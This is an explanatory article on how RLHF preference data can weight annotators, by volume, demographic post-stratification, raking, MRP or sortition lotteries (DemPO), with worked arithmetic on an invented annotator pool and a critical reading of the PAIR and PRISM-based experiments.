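# Weighting Annotators by Demographic Share or by Competence When Aggregating Preferences

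## Annotators, weights and the quantity being estimated

Developers of large language models ask people, called annotators, to judge what the models write. Most often, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of these judgements to train a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and use similar judgements to rank finished models. Annotators disagree a good deal, partly because of haste or misreading and partly because even attentive people may want different things from a chatbot that discusses religion or gives blunt advice. A developer who wants one training signal must therefore decide how much each person's judgements count (the annotator weight) and how to combine the weighted judgements into a single label, ranking or score (the aggregation rule).

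Demographic weighting comes from opinion polling. The developer names a target population whose views the aggregate should reflect, and weights each group in the pool to match its share of that population. Competence weighting gives more weight to annotators who seem to judge well, based on their accuracy on test questions, their agreement with other annotators or how closely their confidence matches their results. The two methods conflict on divisive items, where groups differ systematically. If the developer measures competence by agreement, an annotator from a small group who faithfully reports her group's view will get a low score because she disagrees with most of the pool.

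### From a preference pair to a loss

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected its early data. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate exercise meant to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one the annotator preferred.

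Interfaces often offer a graded scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually keep only the direction of the preference. Bai and colleagues discarded comparisons at the weakest available strength and treated all the others as binary and of equal weight. The strength of annotators' preferences is therefore usually lost before anyone decides how to weight the annotators.

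Annotators can also choose only among the responses they see, so no choice of weights can recover a preference that none of the response pairs let them express. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 language models. When a model produced four candidate responses by independent random sampling, the usual method, only 15% of the sets on average included a response leaning towards traditional values. Asking the model for four responses that represent diverse values raised the figure to 60%.

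The pairs then train a reward model, which gives every response *y* to a prompt *x* a numerical score *r(x, y)*. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(annotator prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2.2 gives 90%. The probabilities depend only on the gaps. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that shifting every score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

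Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For one pair, with *y_c* the chosen response and *y_r* the rejected one, the loss is

ℓ = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is about 0.11 when the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 90%, and 2.30 when it gives it 10%. The fitted scores then guide the training of the language model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself. A response's score is then a constant times the log of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a frozen reference copy.

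Neither formula contains a term for who made the choice. If a quarter of annotators reject a response, the fitted probability is 75% whether they made a mistake or belong to a group that dislikes the response.

### The weights already present in pooled data

Most training code simply averages the loss over all pairs. That looks like a decision not to weight anybody, but it weights people by volume. The notation of Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, makes this easy to see. Suppose annotator *i* supplied *Nᵢ* pairs, and let *Lᵢ* be the average loss over those pairs alone. A general weighted loss is then

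L = (1/Z) Σᵢ wᵢ Lᵢ, where Z = Σᵢ wᵢ

and *wᵢ* is the annotator weight. Now take the plain average over all *N* pairs in the dataset. Each annotator's pairs add up to *Nᵢ* times *Lᵢ*, so the plain average equals

Σᵢ (Nᵢ / N) Lᵢ

which is the general formula with *wᵢ = Nᵢ*. Someone who labelled 500 pairs has a hundred times the influence of someone who labelled five.

The effect can be large. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of their data, or some 4% each on average. They add that the pool changed during the project, so the figure is not exact for the final dataset. Still, a model trained on data like these reflects the tastes of a few prolific people far more than those of the wider pool.

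Setting every *wᵢ* to 1 removes the effect. The loss then divides each pair's contribution by the number of pairs its annotator supplied, so every annotator has the same total weight. Sana and colleagues call this "one person, one voice". It amounts to drawing an annotator at random and then drawing one of that annotator's pairs. This makes the estimate noisier, because one pair from a person who supplied five weighs as much as 100 pairs from a person who supplied 500, and a careless click by the first person does correspondingly more damage.

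The number of pairs an annotator contributes depends on how they score responses as well as how many hours they work. Sana and colleagues trained on PRISM, a public dataset that records annotators' demographics alongside their ratings of model responses. They paired every two responses that the same person had scored differently in the same turn, which gave 57,750 pairs from 1,394 annotators. An annotator who gives three responses three different scores produces three pairs, while one who gives them all the same score produces none. Under plain pooling, annotators who draw finer distinctions therefore have more influence.

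The same problem arises with prompts. Lambert describes how OpenAI had annotators rank between four and nine responses per prompt when it trained InstructGPT. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs to stop the longer lists from dominating. Dividing by *Nᵢ* applies the same correction to annotators.

When the loss is written this way, demographic weighting and competence weighting are competing ways to set *wᵢ*. Filtering is a third, which sets some people's weights to zero.

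### What the aggregate is an estimate of

A weight is right or wrong only relative to some quantity. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, separates several roles that annotators may play: they can extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. For the purpose of choosing weights, these roles come down to three possible targets:

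- a correct answer, whether the facts or the developer's own policy settle what is correct;
- a population's distribution of views, meaning the share of people who would give each answer;
- a decision that the people concerned have a right to make, whether or not it is correct.

Developers rarely say which of these they want, but how they handle annotators offers a clue. OpenAI's InstructGPT team wrote that it was aligning the model to its own preferences as researchers and, according to Coyne, tended to reject candidates who agreed with the team less than 75% of the time. Anthropic selected crowdworkers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and did not filter them on agreement. Bai and colleagues later found that these crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. That is a poor result if the target was the researchers' judgement, but it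 is little evidence about quality either way if the target was what a broad public finds helpful.

### How researchers recruit, filter and reconcile

The best evidence on ordinary practice comes from natural language processing (NLP), the research field that studies language software. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published at the field's main venues between 2018 and 2025. The table shows some of their figures, all as shares of annotation tasks.

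| What the paper reports | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators from a crowdsourcing platform | 46.7% | 25.0% |
| Students, experts, assistants or another named group | 32.2% | 53.1% |
| The paper's authors as annotators | 6.7% | 10.5% |
| Screening of crowdworkers before the task | 24.3% | 17.9% |
| Filtering of annotations afterwards | 28.1% | 23.9% |
| No procedure for resolving disagreement | 77.4% | 75.6% |
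| Majority vote | 14.1% | 12.0% |
| Discussion until consensus | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Disagreement kept as a label distribution | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Votes weighted by reliability or expertise | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Annotators' age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Annotators' gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Annotators' political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Only five of 2,667 tasks explicitly weighted votes by reliability or expertise. Selection on competence is common, however, either before or after the vote. Screening fell from 24.3% to 17.9%, but crowdsourcing fell by nearly half, so screening relative to the number of crowdsourced tasks rose from about half to roughly two-thirds or more. The move from crowdworkers to students and experts also suggests more selection on competence, since recruiting only experts gives everyone else a weight of zero.

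Such filters can change the majority's judgment. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that for 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful.

Demographic weighting faces a more basic obstacle, because a developer cannot match a pool to a population without knowing who is in the pool. Even in the later period, more than nine in ten of the papers' tasks lacked information on the annotators' age or gender. Political orientation, which plausibly affects judgments on many divisive items, was reported for 15 tasks across all eight years.

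The large "no procedure" row includes many studies that did aggregate, with whatever weights the averaging implied, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues put simple averaging there along with tasks where only one person labelled each item. A smaller audit, *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), covers 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long generated texts. About 30% reported some step for resolving disagreement, and of those, 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged and 17% sought consensus. The median study had three annotators, a group that will often include nobody who holds a view shared by one person in five. Only 6% of the papers reported filtering the data, far below the figure in the table, probably in part because Mei and colleagues meant something narrower by filtering, such as attention checks.

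Both audits count only what papers report, so researchers may have taken steps they didn't mention. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for words such as "annotator", so their rates may make the field look better than it is. Only around one task in eight asked for comparisons or preferences, the kind of judgement used to train a reward model. Much less is public about commercial pipelines. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developer collected them.

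### A pool of one hundred

A small invented example lets us compare weighting schemes by arithmetic. A pool of 100 annotators has 80 from group A and 20 from group B, while the target population is 70% A and 30% B. Every item is a choice between two answers. The groups agree on 60% of items and hold opposite views on the other 40%, the divisive items. On any item, each annotator has a 10% chance of voting against their own view by mistake.

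On a shared item, 90% of the pool is expected to vote for the answer that everyone prefers. On a divisive item, B's answer gets 18 votes from the 20 members of group B and 8 from members of group A who choose it by mistake, for 26% of the raw vote. That is between the share of the pool that holds B's view (20%) and the share of the population that does (30%). Errors raise the vote above 20% because group A is larger and makes more of them.

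A reward model that fits these votes exactly puts A's answer ahead by log(74/26), or about 1.05, on a divisive item, and the preferred answer ahead by log(90/10), or about 2.20, on a shared item. The disagreement on the divisive item therefore looks like a milder preference for A's answer. A shared item on which people made mistakes 26% of the time would produce the same gap, so a developer cannot tell from the pooled votes on a single item which situation she is in.

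Group B loses further influence if its members label fewer pairs than A's. Suppose each member of A labels 20 pairs and each member of B labels 10, with the same mix of items. Group A then supplies 1,600 of the 1,800 labeled pairs, and the share of votes for B's answer on divisive items falls from 26% to 19%. Dividing each vote by the number of pairs its annotator labeled restores the 26%, but doesn't correct for B being 20% of the pool and 30% of the population.

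The two groups err at the same rate by construction, so neither is more competent. Any scheme that gives B's annotators lower weights in this pool must base those weights on something other than competence.

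## How quotas and post-stratification weights are computed

Group B makes up 20% of the hypothetical pool of 100 annotators but 30% of the target population. A developer can correct this mismatch by controlling who joins the pool or by changing how much each person's judgements count afterwards. Pollsters' procedures for both apply to annotators with few changes.

### Stratified samples and quotas

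A researcher who draws a stratified sample divides the target population into strata, decides how many people to take from each, and picks them at random within the stratum. Write *Pₛ* for stratum *s*'s share of the population and *ȳₛ* for the average answer among the people picked from it. The estimate for the whole population is then

Σₛ Pₛ ȳₛ

The sample sizes don't have to match the population shares, because each group's average is weighted by its population share, *Pₛ*. With money for 100 annotators, a developer could recruit 50 from each group, estimate B's average more precisely than with 30 people, and still give B a weight of 30%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) applies the same estimator to items instead of people, grouping them into strata by an automatic score. The researchers fix each stratum's quota of human labels before seeing any labels, then weight each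 stratum's average by the number of items it contains.

Random selection requires a list of the population and people on it who agree to take part. Few annotation projects have either, so they recruit by quota, setting a number for each stratum and accepting volunteers until it is full. For a study of online polling in 2016, Pew Research Center asked three commercial panels for more than 10,000 respondents each, all with the same demographic quotas. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, filled 22 strata in roughly equal numbers from the recruitment platform Prolific before weighting to the census. Sana and colleagues used sortition, a lottery that picks a panel meeting the quotas from an existing pool.

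A pool that meets its quotas can have the same demographic make-up as a stratified sample, but nobody knows how likely each person was to be included. If the quota for group B is 30, the developer gets the first 30 members of B who want the work.

### Post-stratification

Post-stratification works on judgements that the developer has already collected. Each annotator in stratum *s* gets the weight

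wₛ = Pₛ / Sₛ

where *Sₛ* is the stratum's share of the pool. In the invented pool, members of A get 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 and members of B get 0.30/0.20 = 1.5. The weights again add up to 100, with 70 from A and 30 from B. On a divisive item, B's answer has 18 votes from B, now worth 27, and 8 mistaken votes from A, now worth 7. Its support rises from 26% to 34%.

The weighted estimate of 34% is higher than the 30% of the population who prefer B's answer because the weights correct the mix of people but not their mistakes. When 10% of everyone votes against their own view, B's answer loses 3 of its 30 points and gains 7 of A's 70, so random error pushes a minority answer up towards 50%. The unweighted estimate of 26% was four points too low.

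The 34% is a correct estimate of how the whole population would vote if it made mistakes as often as the pool does. A developer who knows the error rate *e* can correct for these mistakes by computing (0.34 − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*), which gives 30% here. Survey statisticians have the same problem. According to *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024), methods for making volunteer samples representative assume accurate responses.

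In this example, A's answer still wins the majority vote after weighting, but its lead in a reward model fitted to the votes falls from 1.05 to 0.66.

In training, these weights multiply each annotator's average loss. A developer who applies them to individual pairs instead must also compute *Sₛ* from pairs. If members of B again label half as many pairs each as members of A, B supplies 11% of the pairs. Multiplying B's pairs by 1.5 and A's by 0.875 gives B only 18% of the total weight. Support for B's answer on divisive items is then 24%, lower than if every annotator had counted equally. The correct weights for pairs are 2.7 for B and about 0.79 for A.

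### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a result noisier, because it depends more heavily on fewer people. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size of the statistician Leslie Kish:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted people whose average would be as precise. For the invented pool it is 100² / (80 × 0.875² + 20 × 1.5²) = 10,000 / 106.25, or about 94. The correction reduces precision about as much as losing six annotators would. The formula covers only the loss from unequal weights, as *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) points out, so a high effective sample size is not evidence that the estimate is unbiased.

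A loss of six annotators is small, but the loss grows quickly as a stratum gets scarcer in the pool. In the table below, the pool stays at 100 and B's population share stays at 30%, while the number of B's members in the pool varies.

| Members of B in the pool | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Shift in the result if one of them changes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 | 94 | 1.5 points |
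| 10 | 3 | 69 | 3 points |
| 5 | 6 | 43 | 6 points |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 points |
| 1 | 30 | 11 | 30 points |

Weighting can't represent B if the sample has no members of B. Collecting more pairs from the same people doesn't help much, because if two members of B label 5,000 pairs each, the labels still reflect only two people's preferences. Pollsters often trim extreme weights, which reduces noise but adds bias. Capping B's weight of 15 at 5 would raise the effective sample size from 20 to 64, but B would then carry 12.5% of the total weight instead of 30%.

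False demographic answers also distort scarce strata the most. Some crowdworkers give false answers to protect their privacy, as Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) note in *Position*, a paper on what AI developers can learn from survey research. Suppose the pool has two real members of B and two members of A who say they belong to B. Half of B's weight then goes to people with A's views, and support for B's answer on divisive items drops from 34% to 22%.

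### Raking, when only the totals are known

Post-stratification needs the population share of every stratum. A developer may know what share of adults are women and what share are graduates without knowing what share are women with degrees, especially when the two figures come from different surveys. Raking needs only the separate shares. Pew Research Center, which uses raking as its standard method, says it is the most common way to weight opinion polls.

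The procedure adjusts the weights for one trait at a time and repeats. Suppose a pool of 100 has 40 male graduates, 20 male non-graduates, 20 female graduates and 20 female non-graduates, and the target population is 48% male and 29% graduates.

1. Multiply the men's weights by 0.8 and the women's by 1.3. The sexes now match the target, but graduates carry 58% of the weight.
2. Halve the graduates' weights and multiply everyone else's by 1.69. Graduates are now at 29%, but men have slipped to 43%.
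3. Adjust for sex again, then for education again. Men are now at 47.9% and graduates at 29%, and further rounds close the remaining gap.

Raking matches the total for each trait to the population but preserves the pool's relationship between traits. In this pool, men are more likely than women to be graduates, and this remains true after weighting, so female graduates receive 11.6% of the weight. If men and women in the population are equally likely to have degrees, female graduates should receive 15.1%. A group defined by two traits can therefore remain under-represented even when each trait matches its target. Pew's study reduced this problem by also raking on every pair of demographic traits, which again requires knowing the population shares for those pairs.

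### Multilevel regression, when cells are thin

Each added trait multiplies the number of cells. Two sexes, three age bands, four ethnic groups, three levels of education and four regions make 288 cells, so a pool of 1,000 has fewer than four annotators per cell on average, and some cells will probably be empty. Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) handles this by fitting a statistical model that predicts the answer in each cell from its traits, then averaging the predictions, weighting each cell by its population.

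The model estimates cells with few annotators partly from similar cells. In the simplest version, the estimate for a cell with *n* annotators gives a weight of *n*/(*n* + *k*) to the cell's own average and the rest to the average of similar cells. *k* is large when answers vary a lot within cells and little between them. With *k* = 10, a cell's own average gets 80% of the weight if the cell has 40 annotators, and a sixth if it has two. If both annotators in a cell of two prefer B's answer and average support for it in similar cells is 40%, the model estimates 50% support instead of 100%. This makes the estimates much steadier, but it pulls the estimate for a small group with unusual views towards those of similar groups until enough of its members have taken part.

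MRP can correct for very lopsided samples. Before the 2012 US presidential election, researchers surveyed Xbox users, 93% of them male, and their adjusted estimates agreed with polls of large representative samples. But MRP needs a separate statistical model for every outcome, so it suits rankings of AI models better than training data. A ranking has a few outcomes with thousands of votes each, whereas every prompt in a training set is a new question, often answered by a single annotator.

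### The assumption behind the weights

Every procedure that starts from volunteers, including quotas and MRP, assumes that within a stratum the annotators who took part resemble those who did not. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026) states this formally as two conditions. Given the measured traits, answers have the same distribution in the sample as in the target population, and any combination of traits that occurs in the population can also occur in the sample. Random selection makes the assumption true apart from refusals, but a developer using volunteers has to argue that it holds.

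The assumption fails when whatever leads people to sign up also affects how they judge. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist who is annoyed by cars in bike lanes. She may be more likely to accept a job labelling photographs of bike lanes, and more likely to see violations in them. Weighting by age or sex would not correct this bias.

Suppose that in the invented pool, everyone in group B's population holds the group's view on divisive items, but only 60% of those who volunteer do. B's 20 annotators then cast 11.6 votes for B's answer instead of 18, and its weighted support is 24% instead of 34%. The weights still match the 70/30 split and the effective sample size is still 94, so a developer who checks only those figures will miss the failure.

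Weights can correct for easily observed differences between crowdworkers and the public, such as age and education. About 80% of the people who labelled Bai and colleagues' data were 45 or younger and more than 70% had degrees, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers align their models. Other differences can remain after adjustment. In *Are Mechanical Turk worker samples representative of health status and health behaviors*, Walters, Christakis and Wright (2018) compared 984 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, surveyed in 2016, with national health surveys, adjusting for sex, race, education, income and employment. Workers under 30 were about a third as likely to smoke as other Americans their age. Workers in their thirties were about three times as likely as others their age to screen positive for depression, while those over 50 were less likely to. Workers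 with "masters" status, which Amazon gives for a record of accurate work, did not differ significantly from the rest except in the share of women, so selecting workers for accuracy would not have removed these health differences.

Volunteers also differ from other people in their attitudes to AI, which are closer than health to preferences about chatbots. In late 2024 the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, asked the same questions of 1,510 Americans from Prolific, using the platform's "representative sample" option, and 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other polling companies. The samples still differed significantly on 82% of items after weighting to the census. Support for a ban on developing sentient AI was 57% on Prolific and 66% in the other sample. Among Prolific respondents, 64% had held a conversation with a robot or an AI, compared with 29% in the other sample. Age,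 sex, income, politics and experience with AI together explained only about 4% of the gap in moral concern for AI. The comparison sample also came from online panels, so it is an imperfect standard, but at least one of the two samples must represent Americans poorly on these questions.

*Hybrid Panels* (2026), a study of survey panels that combine people with AI, found a similar pattern in who is willing to join one. People who said they were likely to take part viewed AI more favourably, leaned further right and were more often male than those who did not. The two groups did not differ in education, so weighting by education would not change the gap in attitudes.

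Pew Research Center's *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* measured how much of this kind of bias weighting removes by comparing 30,000 interviews from its three panels with 24 benchmarks from high-quality federal surveys. Without weights, the estimates missed by 8.4 percentage points on average. No weighting procedure got the average below 6 points, so even the best removed only about 30% of the bias. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5 but left the average bias at 6.3.

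The choice of traits mattered more than the choice of method. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to the basic demographics removed a further 1.4 points of bias, while the most elaborate methods removed at most 0.3 points more than raking. The added traits helped most on questions related to them. On questions about political engagement, the average bias was 22.3 points without weights. Demographic weights removed 2.9 points, and adding the political traits brought the bias down to 10.6. This suggests asking annotators about their religion, politics or use of AI when prompts touch on those subjects, even though a census may not have matching population totals.

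Weights can also do harm if the developer picks the wrong target population. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) reports a survey of AI users, who are younger and better educated than adults in general. Weighting these respondents to match all adults would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI, which would have added bias to an estimate of what users think. A developer faces the same choice when deciding whether a chatbot should reflect its users or everyone it affects. If B made up 30% of adults but only 15% of users, B's annotators in the invented pool would need a weight of 1.5 to match adults, giving 34% support for B's answer, or 0.75 to match users, giving 22%.

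### PAIR: weighting by copying labels

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-stratification improves a trained model in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Their method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), computes the usual weights, multiplies them all by a constant, rounds them to whole numbers and copies each annotation until it appears that many times. Multiplying the invented pool's weights of 0.875 and 1.5 by 8 gives exactly 7 and 12. Copying works with any training code, though weighting the loss directly would avoid the rounding.

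The researchers started from 3,000 English-language tweets, each with 15 yes-or-no annotations for offensive language and 15 for hate speech. They picked 12 annotations per tweet and recorded the share of yes answers, *p*. They then simulated a population with two equally common types of annotator. Type A says yes to a tweet with probability *p* − *β*, and type B with probability *p* + *β*, within the limits of 0 and 1. They varied *β* from 0.05 to 0.30. For each value they built four datasets:

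| Dataset | Annotations per tweet from type A | Annotations per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

Copying annotations restores the balance but adds no information. By Kish's formula, the 12 annotations in the adjusted set carry as much information as 8 equally weighted ones, fewer than the 9 that the simulated annotators supplied. The design also guarantees that the assumption behind the weights holds, because type alone determines how annotators differ and the three from type B are a random draw from their type. The assumption is less secure in real pools, where demographic traits predict individual judgements far less well. The experiment therefore tests only whether correct weights carry through to a model.

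Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, on 2,000 of the tweets and tested it on 500, averaging over five training runs. They measured calibration as the average distance between the model's predicted probability of a yes and *p*, and accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's flags that are correct with the share of tweets needing a flag that the model flags.

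For offensive language, models trained on the unbalanced sets were worse calibrated, and increasingly so as *β* grew. Weighting fixed most of this, as the adjusted set gave almost the same calibration as the representative one at every value of *β*. F1 hardly differed between the four sets. In the larger unbalanced set, three-quarters of the annotations come from type A, which lowers the expected share of yes answers by *β*/2, or 15 points at most. This shifts nearly every prediction, but it changes the yes-or-no label only for tweets that start just above 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy would therefore conclude that the make-up of the pool made no difference. That mistake would matter for a reward model, because training uses the size of the gap between two scores as well as its direction.

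For hate speech, PAIR did not improve calibration or F1, and for *β* between 0.10 and 0.20 the models trained on the other three sets were all better calibrated than the one trained on the representative set. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of hate speech (16.7% of annotations) and the design of the simulation. The design probably also distorted the benchmark used to test the models. When nobody in the original data called a tweet hateful, type A's probability cannot fall below zero while type B's still rises by *β*, so the simulated population's true rate is *β*/2. The test still compares the model with *p* = 0, so it penalises a model that correctly learns the population's rate.

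That distortion disappears for tweets on which the original annotators were split, with *p* between 0.4 and 0.6. The researchers repeated the experiment on only these tweets, 267 for offensive language and 360 for hate speech. Calibration for offensive language improved as before. For hate speech, the representative and adjusted sets now seemed to give better calibration and F1 than the unbalanced ones, though the samples were small and the researchers simulated each dataset only once.

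## Demographic weighting tested in model training and model rankings

The PAIR experiment simulated its annotators. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used real people's judgements and also found that models fine-tuned on different demographic groups' preferences behaved differently. The 27,375 ratings of model responses came from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did.

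Correcting a skewed pool of annotators is a much milder change than training on one group alone. Sana and colleagues tested such corrections with Democratic Preference Optimization (DemPO), which bases its weights on the lotteries that select citizens' assemblies.

### A lottery over panels

A citizens' assembly is a panel of randomly selected residents who deliberate on a policy question. Organisers invite thousands of people at random and draw the panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as graduates, volunteer more readily than others, so organisers impose quotas, which might require 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* that quotas nearly always force unequal odds, because volunteers from underrepresented groups must have a higher chance of selection. In nine of the ten real assemblies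 they examined, an older algorithm that filled panels one person at a time left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

Their replacement, LEXIMIN, holds a lottery among whole panels that meet every quota. It sets each panel's probability so that the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer is as high as possible, then does the same for the second-lowest chance, and so on. There are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding whichever panel would most improve the lottery, until no addition helps. In the ten assemblies, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance that everyone would have had in a lottery without quotas.

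In the invented pool of 80 annotators from A and 20 from B, a panel of 50 that matches the 70/30 population needs 35 from A and 15 from B. Each annotator from A then has a 35/80 = 0.4375 chance of selection, and each annotator from B has a 15/20 = 0.75 chance. These chances are half the post-stratification weights of 0.875 and 1.5. Sortition with exact quotas on a single trait therefore gives the same relative weights as post-stratification.

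The match no longer holds when the quotas allow a range. For example, if the panel may include 14, 15 or 16 members of B, LEXIMIN always picks 14, because this frees seats for members of A, who have the lowest chance of selection. B, the scarce group, then gets 28% of the weight instead of 30%, even though the tolerance looks neutral.

Other lotteries can meet the same quotas with different selection odds, which would give annotators different weights. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes the lottery with the highest entropy, which makes every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), a volunteer under LEXIMIN who guesses which traits are in short supply can falsely claim them and raise their chance of selection to as high as 1. Annotators had no reason to do this in the DemPO experiment, which ran the lottery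 on data collected earlier for another purpose, but they might if a developer announced such a scheme in advance.

### Why the soft loss equals the expected hard loss

DemPO uses the lottery in one of two ways. Hard Panel draws a single panel *S* of *k* annotators and trains only on their preference pairs, giving each member equal weight. Soft Panel keeps the whole pool and sets each annotator's weight to *πᵢ*, the probability that the lottery selects them. If *Lᵢ* is annotator *i*'s average loss, the two training losses are

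L_hard(S) = (1/k) Σ_{i in S} Lᵢ

L_soft = (Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ) / (Σᵢ πᵢ)

Sana and colleagues prove that the soft loss is the average of the hard loss over all the panels the lottery might draw:

1. Let *Iᵢ* be 1 if annotator *i* is on the panel and 0 if not. The hard loss is then (1/k) Σᵢ Iᵢ Lᵢ, a sum over the whole pool.
2. Averaged over the lottery, *Iᵢ* is *πᵢ*. The expected hard loss is therefore (1/k) Σᵢ πᵢ Lᵢ.
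3. Every panel has *k* members, so the *Iᵢ* always add up to *k*, and the *πᵢ* must too. Replacing *k* with Σᵢ πᵢ gives the soft loss.

The proof applies to the loss of any fixed model. It does not imply that training on the soft loss gives the average of the models that separate panels would produce, since each of those models would also fit the quirks of its panel's few members. But both schemes have the same demographic target and Soft Panel has more data, so it should do at least as well as a typical hard panel.

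### The experiment on PRISM

The preferences came from PRISM, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through Prolific. Each participant filled in a survey and was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on a subject related to their values and two on a subject controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 language models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider that recorded a score from 1 to 100, then continued with the highest-scoring model.

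Sana and colleagues set quotas to match the US adult population on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each quota covered a single attribute, so, as with raking, combinations of attributes could still be over- or underrepresented. The largest panel that met every quota, with each share allowed to vary by a tenth of its value, had 145 members.

The researchers then used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They also trained a version on PRISM's own US sample, which Kirk and colleagues had matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Every version received 3,538 training updates, so the smaller datasets were repeated many more times.

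The evaluation used a 75-clause constitution for AI behaviour from an earlier project in which about 1,000 US adults had proposed rules and voted on them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause and ranked the five models' answers to each of the 3,000 questions. It ranked each set of answers five times, with the answers shuffled each time. The table shows the results for the largest model.

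| Training data | Annotators | Preference pairs | Approximate passes over the data | Average number of the four rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No fine-tuning | – | – | – | 1.49 |

Hard Panel won 61.8% of its direct comparisons with the full-pool model, and Soft Panel won 52.0%. The five versions ranked in the same order at all three model sizes. Soft Panel's lead over the full pool, measured in rivals beaten, grew from 0.04 with the smallest model to 0.08 with the largest.

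### How much of the gain comes from representation

Soft Panel's two-point advantage over the full-pool model is the closest thing here to a test of demographic weighting, because both models use the same pairs. But the models differ in more than the demographic correction. The full-pool model weights annotators by how much they annotated, while Soft Panel first gives everyone the same total weight and then applies the selection probabilities. Sana and colleagues did not train a model with equal weight per annotator and no demographic correction, so some or all of the two points could come from giving the most prolific annotators less weight.

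Hard Panel's larger gain is harder to attribute to representation. Soft Panel's loss is the average over all representative panels, so if a representative mix of people had produced the gain, Soft Panel should have captured most of it. Sana and colleagues suggest that Hard Panel beat the US sample because LEXIMIN protects people with scarce combinations of traits and treats demographically identical people alike. But Soft Panel's weights come from the same LEXIMIN lottery, so these properties cannot explain why Hard Panel beat Soft Panel.

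The two versions trained on small datasets finished first and second, which suggests that dataset size or repetition matters. Both trained on each pair many times and moved further from the starting model than the others did. To check whether that distance explained the order, Sana and colleagues retrained both with fewer updates, so that they moved about as far as the others. The order stayed the same. Even then, Hard Panel trained on its data about 12 times, compared with twice for Soft Panel.

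A fair test would compare several panels of 145 that meet the quotas with several panels of 145 drawn at random. Sana and colleagues drew one panel that met the quotas and report no random ones. Their 95% interval for Hard Panel's win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, reflects variation among questions, not among panels, so the win rate for another panel drawn by the same lottery could fall well outside it.

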